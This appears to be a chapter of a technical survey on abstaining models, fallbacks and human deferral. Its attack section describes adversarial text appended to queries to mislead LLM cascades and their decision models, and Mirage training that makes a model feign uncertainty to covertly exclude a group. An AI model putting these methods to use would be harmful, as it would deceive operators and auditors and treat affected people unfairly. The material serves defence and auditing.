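Models tend to decline hard cases, so a reviewer who gets 5% of all cases wrong may get far more of the declined ones wrong. An operator who overlooks this and keeps the threshold at 98% will send the reviewer cases that the model has an 80% chance of getting right. If the reviewer gets 30% of these wrong, each costs $320 on average, compared with $200 if the model answers. At a threshold of 53%, a model with two categories would hardly ever abstain.

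### A simple controller that takes over

In 2001 Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes a fallback for machines such as aircraft. The design, called Simplex, combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions. It switches to the simple controller if an action may be unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

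The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. The states from which it can recover are called the recoverable region. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every half second, the car can travel 10 metres between checks. The module therefore has to start braking at any check that finds an obstacle less than 50 metres away.

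Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the module rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and lets the rest through, without having to determine whether they are correct. Because this test depends on the machine's state and not on the controller's confidence, it can stop confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold can't. Most classification tasks have no equivalent test, because nobody can tell from a wrong diagnosis alone that it is about to cause harm.

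Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The secondary controller can offer much less than the normal software because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to maintain or restore safety. Sha requires that faults in the normal software can't corrupt the secondary controller or the switch, and that the secondary controller runs on time and works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

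### What happens on a real robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They used two settings of a simple path-following controller as fallbacks. For each setting and for different path curvatures, they calculated in advance the states from which the robot would provably return to the path without straying more than one metre from it. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop.

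Every 50 milliseconds, the decision module predicts where the proposed action would take the robot. If at least one fallback could recover from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the last fallback that passed the test takes over. It hands control back once the robot is inside a smaller region around the path, which prevents rapid switching.

Jäger and colleagues then made the main controller steer the wrong way and measured the robot's largest deviation from the path, in metres:

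| Test | Predicting 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the equations used in the proof | 0.98 | – | – |
| Detailed simulation, circular track | 3.28 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Real robot, circular tracks | 11.44 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

The proof held only for the equations, which leave out effects such as wheel slip that are part of the robot's behaviour. Predicting further ahead makes the module switch earlier, which restores a safety margin. But Jäger and colleagues chose that margin by experiment, so the evidence that it is large enough comes from tests, not the proof. On an urban track, they also tested a neural network trained on human driving, with the module predicting 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end of the route. The module's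 decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most.

Keeping a machine safe doesn't ensure that it completes its task. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a supervisor sometimes took over a drone to avoid other traffic. With a standard recurrent network in control, these interruptions caused about 47% of otherwise successful missions to fail. Networks designed to handle interruptions reduced that share to 24–38%. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise found that vehicle-level safety checks alone did not keep a mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

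Safety overrides can also help a system complete its mission. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), one learned flight controller completed 6 or 7 of 36 attempts at a mission without a safety shield, and 19 or 20 with one. The shield backs the drone away from obstacles, adjusts its course slightly or holds it in place. Almost half of the attempts with the shield still failed, so it didn't make up for a weak controller.

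### When the fallback is to stop

A driverless car can often stop, and regulators have built their rules around this. Engineers call this a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it can mean pulling over or braking to a halt in the lane. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), must monitor and report their performance on the road. A draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate, because a stopped car can still be in danger or endanger others.

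The draft rules did not fully deal with cars that stop in unsafe places. The engineering association SAE noted in *ADS* (2026), its comment on the draft, that manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach the mitigated risk condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

Driverless cars can also get in the way of emergency services. In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued a public call to action about the problem. Its letter describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after similar incidents.

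An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can fail when it depends on the faulty part. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but it relies on the car's perception, which had just failed.

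How confident the model must be for the car to keep driving depends on where the car would stop. If stopping on an empty street is 1% as bad as the error it might prevent, the car should stop whenever the model's confidence is below 99%. If stopping on a railway crossing is 60% as bad, the car should stop only when confidence is below 40%. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

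### A slower method that is always right

Sha's simplest example is a program that sorts a list. BubbleSort is slow, but programmers can prove it correct. A faster, more complex program may contain errors, so Sha lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then tests whether the output is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. If the list has to be ready within 10 seconds and BubbleSort needs 7, the fast program and the check have 3 seconds in total.

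This system always returns a correct list, however bad the fast program is. It works because checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and because the slow method is always right.

Real-time classification uses this structure but only assumes that the last stage is right. Baruah and colleagues sort a developer's estimates by how much harm an error in each could do. Overestimating how often an early model answers merely makes the cascade slower than expected. Underestimating a model's longest running time can make the cascade miss a safety-critical deadline, and a wrong classification can be just as serious.

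The assumption about the last stage is worth testing on the inputs that reach it, because accuracy on ordinary inputs can be very misleading, as it was for the last model in Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade. If 20% of inputs reach the last stage and it gets 15% of them wrong, it adds 3 percentage points to the joint error.

### Training a model around a person's strengths

A person is the usual fallback when a machine can't stop and no proven method exists. People also make mistakes, though not always on the same cases as the model. Suppose a set of X-rays is split evenly between two kinds. A model reads 85% of each kind correctly, while a radiologist reads 95% of the first kind correctly but only 75% of the second. Either one alone is right 85% of the time. If the radiologist reads all of the first kind and the model reads all of the second, together they are right 90% of the time. A threshold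 on the model's confidence can't produce this division, because the model is equally good at both kinds.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to find such divisions. Training counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. The model can therefore give up accuracy on cases the person handles well to improve on the rest. If it raised its accuracy on the second kind of X-ray to 90%, the pair would be right 92.5% of the time, however badly the model did on the first kind.

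Mozannar and Sontag (2020) did this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by adding a "defer" category. Their loss is the abstention loss described earlier, except that the fixed weight 1 − d on abstaining becomes 1 if the expert got the training example right and 0 if not. Mao notes that this loss is Bayes-consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible model, the model defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer. A smudged digit that is a 7 with 70% probability therefore goes to an expert who is right about such digits 90% of the time, but not to one who is right 60% of the time.

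The training data must include the expert's own answer to each example, which hospitals may have only for past cases. Training also fits the rule to the people who gave those answers, so an operator should test it again when the staff changes.

### CoDoC and the screening trials after it

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that applies the idea without retraining the diagnostic model. CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. It uses these to learn at which confidence scores the clinicians have been more reliable than the model.

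On past data from breast cancer screening in the UK, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the normal procedure, in which two clinicians read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did this with the same rate of missed cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. These results assume that clinicians would judge the deferred cases as they did in the past, when no model had selected them.

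Later studies in working clinics mostly gave the AI less independence. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, and an AI risk score determined whether a second did too. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% fewer readings. In a non-randomised German study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) examined a system closer to an abstaining model. It marked scans it rated normal with high confidence, warned radiologists who had dismissed a scan it rated highly suspicious, and left the others unmarked. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. Both studies support using confidence to direct radiologists' attention, but neither tested CoDoC's larger step of letting the model's decision replace theirs.

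### Limited staff, delays and handovers

Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose they finish 10 an hour on average, and that both arrivals and handling times vary at random. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(10 − a) hours when a cases arrive per hour. That is 30 minutes at 8 cases an hour and two hours at 9.5. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. A 19% increase in abstentions can therefore quadruple the delay, so an operator needs spare capacity or a second fallback for when the queue is full.

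Abstentions also tend to come at the same time, because conditions that make one machine abstain often make others abstain too. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent many requests for confirmation to its remote staff at once. Waymo said the backlog had delayed responses and added to congestion. An attacker might try to cause such a surge. US Senator Markey (2026) wrote in a letter to NHTSA that companies' standards and qualifications for remote staff vary widely.

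A person taking over a moving car needs time to understand the situation. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require the car to enter a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains for a handover. A second fallback like this is sensible wherever a person may not respond in time.

What people are told about an abstention also affects their judgement. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people judged wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Telling them that the model had deferred, without showing its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy. An operator should therefore measure people's accuracy on deferred cases, using the screen they will work with. Their accuracy in ordinary work may overestimate this figure because deferred cases are harder, or underestimate it because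 a warning makes people more careful.

### A defibrillator that can abstain

*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) is about public defibrillators, which tell bystanders whether to shock a patient whose heart has stopped pumping. This decision leaves no time to consult anyone. Chest compressions distort the heart signal, so the device normally prompts the rescuer to pause while it analyses the rhythm. Longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival.

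Lim and colleagues trained three small networks to classify the heart rhythm during chest compressions. A network trained on balanced data first classifies the rhythm as "shock" or "no shock". A second network, trained mostly on examples of that class, then classifies it again. If even this network gives the other answer, the evidence is weak and the system reports the rhythm as indeterminate. Unlike an ordinary cascade, this one gives an answer only when two networks agree.

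In the study, an indeterminate result counts as "no shock". That is harmless if the patient has a normal rhythm, but it withholds a shock from a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that needs one. Lim and colleagues suggest that the device could instead ask for the usual pause and analyse a clean signal, but they did not test this. The cascade recognised 98.2% of ventricular fibrillation when indeterminate results counted as misses, and 99.1% when they were left out. About half of the misses were therefore indeterminate results, which the device could analyse again during a pause.

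Lim and colleagues tested whether the cascade abstained on the right signals by comparing it with four other rules that abstained equally often. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when compressions were as strong as the heart signal, and when they were twice as strong and other noise was present.

| Rule for abstaining | Equal strength, no other noise | Twice as strong, other noise |
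|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the cascade | 2.82 | 4.35 |
| Probability closest to the device's threshold | 2.94 | 4.82 |
| No majority decision among the three networks | 3.20 | 4.89 |
| Smallest margin, or highest entropy | 3.30 | 5.28 |

The cascade had the lowest error rate in all twelve conditions, but it beat the second rule by an average of only 0.25 percentage points, or about 25 errors in 10,000 answers. The margin and entropy rules probably did worst because they abstain near a probability of 50%, while the device's threshold was 70%.

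With compression noise as strong as the heart signal, only 1.1% to 1.5% of results were indeterminate, so pauses would be rare. The cascade also met the two accuracy standards that Lim and colleagues had enough patients to assess, but it met neither when the noise was twice as strong. One commercial system gives no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and another pauses to confirm its result in 27.7%. Those figures come from real resuscitations, whereas Lim and colleagues added recorded compression noise to clean heart signals, so the cascade may abstain more often in use.

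### Learning from each request for help

When a person answers a declined case, the model can learn from the answer and ask less often. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out what such a learner should guarantee. In each round, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and after "I don't know" it observes the right answer, possibly with noise. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate to within a chosen margin. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also stay below a limit that doesn't depend on how long it runs.

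The simplest such learner works like El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect learning, except that it keeps learning while in use. Whenever its candidate rules disagree, it asks for the right answer, which eliminates at least one of them. A learner that starts with 1,000 candidates therefore asks at most 999 times and is never wrong. One that always answers with the majority of the candidates would make at most 9 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Avoiding 9 mistakes can thus take 999 requests, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are very harmful.

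The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so future inputs don't have to resemble past ones. But the true rule must be among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner can eliminate every good approximation and confidently give wrong answers.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) is about mistakes that can't be undone. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of action and learn from the bad results, which doesn't work if a single bad result can be catastrophic. Small risks also accumulate. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of surviving that many rounds, the risk per round has to be about one in a million.

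Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm whose share of rounds spent asking approaches zero over time, as does its shortfall in safety compared with the mentor. It asks at random moments to learn, and whenever the mentor has not taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the result to settings where each action changes the situations that follow.

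The result depends on the mentor always being available and responding before the learner has to act. The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so if the mentor is reckless, the learner will be too. The mentor's behaviour also has to be simple enough to learn. Finally, an action that is safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because two camera images can be almost identical except for a child in the road.

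## Attacks on abstaining models and cascades

The savings and guarantees described so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat the system. An attacker who can alter its inputs may want any of four things:

| Aim | What the altered input has to do | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A confident wrong answer | Mislead a model while keeping its score above the threshold | An error that nobody reviews |
| Needless abstention | Push the score of a right answer below the threshold | Delay, and extra work for a fallback that may have little spare capacity |
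| Needless use of the expensive models | Make the early stages pass the input on | Higher costs and slower service |
| An answer from the weak model | Make an early stage keep an input it should have passed on | An error that a later stage would have avoided |

An attack, unlike an accidental shift in the inputs, can target the inputs on which the system is weakest. A low error rate on a calibration set is therefore little protection against attacks.

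### Does abstaining help against adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. In many image tests, no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its brightness range. The model often gives the wrong answer with high confidence, so an ordinary confidence threshold doesn't make it abstain.

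Many researchers have tried to build detectors that recognise altered inputs and abstain on them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Some failed even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect such failures. Suppose a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either classifies it correctly or abstains. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

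1. If the detector answers the altered image, return its answer.
2. If it abstains, search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector does answer, and return that answer.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector does not abstain on it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector classifies it correctly.

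Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 becomes a detector for changes of up to ε if it abstains whenever some image within ε/2 of its input would get a different answer. The detector accepts a wrong answer only if the classifier gives that answer for every image within ε/2 of the altered one. One of those images lies halfway back to the original, and the classifier gets it right, so the detector abstains. The option to abstain therefore doubles the size of change that a system can withstand, but cannot increase it further.

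The search in step 2 would take far too long in practice. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. A detector that seems to imply an extraordinary classifier is therefore suspect. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One reported 75% accuracy under changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who took the detector into account.

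Tramèr's proof has three conditions. First, the size of a change must be a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers placed on an object, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, doesn't meet this condition. The other two conditions are that abstaining counts as an error on an unaltered input, but not on an altered one, however small the change.

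The last condition does not account for attackers who want needless abstention. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined a detector for handwritten digits that rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. They could make it abstain on 99.30% of the test images with a change of at most 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They therefore penalized abstentions, with a smaller penalty for larger changes.

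Abstaining can still help under this cost. Suppose a classifier is right on every original input, and each input is at least 0.75ε from the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. A change of size ε can push some inputs across the boundary. If the classifier abstains within 0.25ε of the boundary, it still answers correctly after any change smaller than 0.5ε. A larger change, up to ε, can make it abstain but cannot make it answer wrongly.

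Chen and colleagues built an approximate version that searches for a nearby input with a different answer and abstains if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, they counted an image as lost if an attacker could cause an error with a change of up to 8/255, or an abstention with a change of up to a tenth of that. Their method lost 42.9% of images, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative. With changes twice as large, it lost 78.1%.

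Detecting attacks remains difficult. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier's answers, using attacks designed to fool both. The system abstains if the second network gives the classifier's answer too low a probability, which is a softer form of requiring two models to agree. On CIFAR-10, it rejected about 5.5% of unaltered images. About 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the check, though the method still beat the older detectors it was compared with. When the attacker instead limited the total change to the image, a kind of attack the network had not trained on, about 96% of the attacks that fooled the classifier got past the check.

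### Why a cascade of certified models is not certified

Some classifiers can produce a certificate, which is a proof that no attack changing the input by up to a given amount would alter their answer. They can't always find one, so several models can be combined in a cascade, where each model answers if it has a certificate and otherwise passes the input to the next model. Wong and colleagues built such cascades in 2018 and treated the cascade's answer as certified whenever the model that gave it had a certificate.

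Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates can be invalid even if every model's certificates are valid. In their two-model counterexample, the inputs are numbers and the certificates cover changes of up to 1. Model 1 answers "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it. Model 2 answers "cat" below 5 and "dog" above it. Each model can certify its answer if the input is more than 1 away from its dividing line.

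| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dog, no certificate | Cat, certified | Cat, certified |
| 1.2 | Dog, certified | Not used | Dog, certified |

The two inputs are 0.7 apart, but the cascade certifies a different answer for each. Both models' certificates are correct. Model 2 answers "cat" for everything from −0.5 to 1.5, and Model 1 answers "dog" for everything from 0.2 to 2.2. But each certificate covers only one model's answers, and a small change to the input can also switch which model the cascade uses. Cascades with ordinary confidence thresholds have the same problem.

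Mangal and colleagues then searched for such inputs in the cascades that Wong and colleagues had published. The table shows results for four of the 15 cascades, as percentages of test images.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, still right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 0.1, small networks | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3, large networks | 58.0 | 65.5 | 9.7 |
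| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large networks | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small networks | 20.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |

The first row is the most extreme case, which the paper's abstract reports as a claim of 97% and a result of 11%. A single model from that cascade would have guaranteed 95.5%.

The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that the accuracy of the attacked cascades was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best member, but their tables show this for only 7 of the 15. A stronger attack could find more errors in the other 8. On MNIST, a slower version of the attack reduced one cascade's accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

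### Voting with certificates

Mangal and colleagues propose a vote in place of the cascade. Every model runs, and the answer with the most votes wins. The result is certified only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

A model with a certificate keeps its vote under any permitted change. In the worst case, every model without one switches to the strongest rival, and the inequality ensures that the winner stays ahead. With three certified votes for "cat", one for "dog" and one uncertified vote, the result is certified because 3 > 1 + 1. The input 0.5 in the earlier example has one certified vote for "cat" and one uncertified vote, so the result gets no certificate.

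The vote loses the cascade's savings in computation because every model has to run. It also helps only if the models' strengths overlap by the right amount. Suppose three models can each certify the right answer on 50 of 100 inputs. If exactly two of them succeed on each of 75 inputs, the vote certifies all 75. If all three succeed on the same 50, it certifies only those 50.

Mangal and colleagues didn't achieve such a gain with real networks. Wong and colleagues had trained each later model only on the examples that earlier ones couldn't certify, so the models did well on mostly different examples. With equal votes, the first cascade in the table fell to 0.01% certified accuracy. When Mangal and colleagues fitted the weights to the data, nearly all the weight went to one model, and the vote matched the best single model in 14 of 15 cases. Networks trained separately on all the data were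 too similar for voting to help. The guarantee is sound, but for now an operator might as well use the best certified model alone.

An abstaining cascade could also keep a guarantee by answering only when all the models give the same answer and at least one of them has a certificate for it. If some model gave a different certified answer on a nearby input, that certificate would also cover the original input, so the model would have given the different answer there too and the cascade would have abstained. An attacker could still make the cascade abstain, and every model would again have to run.

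### Attacks on cascades of language models

Sun, Chen and Li tested attacks on language model cascades in *When Efficiency Backfires* (May 2026), with nine datasets and 33 configurations. The cascades followed the design of FrugalGPT, with two or three language models and a small decision model after each stage but the last. The decision model either accepts the answer or passes the query to the next language model. The last language model always answers, so the study doesn't cover needless abstention.

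The attacker could only add text to a query. Sun and colleagues tuned one part of this text to mislead the early model and another to mislead the decision model, while checking that the second part didn't undo the effect of the first. They could also choose what share of the early model's wrong answers the cascade should pass on. The table shows the effect on a cascade that classified news headlines about gold prices.

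| Share of wrong answers the attacker wants passed on | Accuracy | Token cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.4 |
| 0% | 23% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 41% | 14.6 |
| 100% | 63% | 22.5 |

At 0% abstention, the early model's wrong answers become final, which severely reduces accuracy but makes the cascade cheaper. At 100%, the stronger model corrects some of those answers, and the cost rises by two thirds. An operator who monitors only spending could therefore mistake the most harmful attack, the one that stops abstention, for an efficiency gain.

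In the worst cases across all the tests, the attacks reduced accuracy by 84.6%, raised token cost by 148.9% and raised running time by 108.9%. These figures come from different attacks, and the percentages are relative, so a fall in accuracy from 78% to 21% counts as a 73.1% reduction.

The attacks with the largest effects required full read access to the early models, the decision models and the rules of the cascade. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker without this access, who tunes the text on one cascade and uses it unchanged on another. The table gives examples of accuracy before and after an attack that aimed to keep wrong answers at the first stage.

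| Attacked cascade | Whole cascade | Large model alone | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for tuning | 78% → 21% | 76% → 63% | 86.5% → 18% |
| Different open models | 82.5% → 43.5% | 84% → 69% | 82.5% → 52% |
| Commercial models | 93.5% → 76% | 94.5% → 87% | 98.5% → 73% |

In each case the cascade lost far more accuracy than its large model did alone. The first cascade began with GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The commercial cascade was less fragile, but its decision model's error rate still rose from 1.5% to 27% of queries.

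Sun and colleagues also argue that cascades are less accurate than their last model even without an attack. This is true only if the last model does better on the inputs that the early stages answer. In the first row of the table, the cascade was right on 78% of unaltered queries and the large model on 76%. The evidence that attacks widen the accuracy gap is much stronger.

Four defences were tested on the headline cascade. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the model's internal representation of the added text. The other three are filters that try to remove suspicious text by looking for improbable wording, abnormal patterns of characters, or unusually few characters per token. Against the attack that had cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, smoothing raised it to only 29%, and the filters raised it to between 41.5% and 50%.

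Stricter filters also interfered with harmless queries. At its strictest setting, the filter based on characters per token stopped 79% of these attacks but affected 45.5% of harmless queries. The pattern filter affected 6.5% of harmless queries but stopped only 25.5% of the attacks. Sun and colleagues recommend stronger decision models, tests under attack and monitoring for unusual rates of passing queries on. Monitoring should cover falls in this rate as well as rises, since a fall may mean that the weak model isn't passing on queries it can't answer.

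### When the operator feigns uncertainty

Both outside attackers and a model's own operator might abuse abstention. Lorenz and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who tamper with training data so that a model sends many inputs to its fallback. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers an operator who deliberately makes its own model abstain. For example, a lender might want to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It could make its model mark them as uncertain, then send them through a long review that many will abandon.

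Rabanser and colleagues show that this is easy to arrange with a training method they call Mirage. Outside the chosen group, the model trains normally. Inside it, the model learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the categories, with a little extra, ε, for the right one. With C categories, the right one gets a target probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C.

With ε = 0.2, Mirage lowers the model's confidence in a correct yes-or-no loan decision to 60%. The model still gives the right answer, but it abstains if the threshold is above 60%. Gatekeeper, the training method for early stages described above, instead lowers confidence on wrong answers.

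In one test, Mirage targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, a group that made up 2.16% of the data. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it. Its overall accuracy also barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group of people but is right about 94% of the time on them, its uncertainty isn't genuine. The average calibration error can still be low if the group is small. In the loan test, it rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the error among predictions near the targeted confidence level was 11.4%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore have the auditor check each range of confidence separately.

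A dishonest operator could also invent the confidence scores it reports to the auditor. Confidential Guardian prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to a model, which it can't change afterwards. It then proves that this model produced the scores for a set of reference examples, and that the calibration error in every confidence range is below a public limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but nothing about its parameters.

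Auditing the loan model took 0.42 seconds per reference example on a laptop, or about seven minutes for 1,000 examples. Auditing a much larger network that predicts age from photographs would take an estimated 333 seconds per example, or nearly four days for 1,000. The reference examples also have to include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know in advance which group that is. A failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident.

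A calibration audit can also miss an operator who makes the model less accurate for a group, for example by leaving most of that group out of the training data. The model's low confidence would then be justified, so the model could pass the audit. To catch this, an auditor would also have to compare accuracy and abstention rates between groups and ask why they differ.
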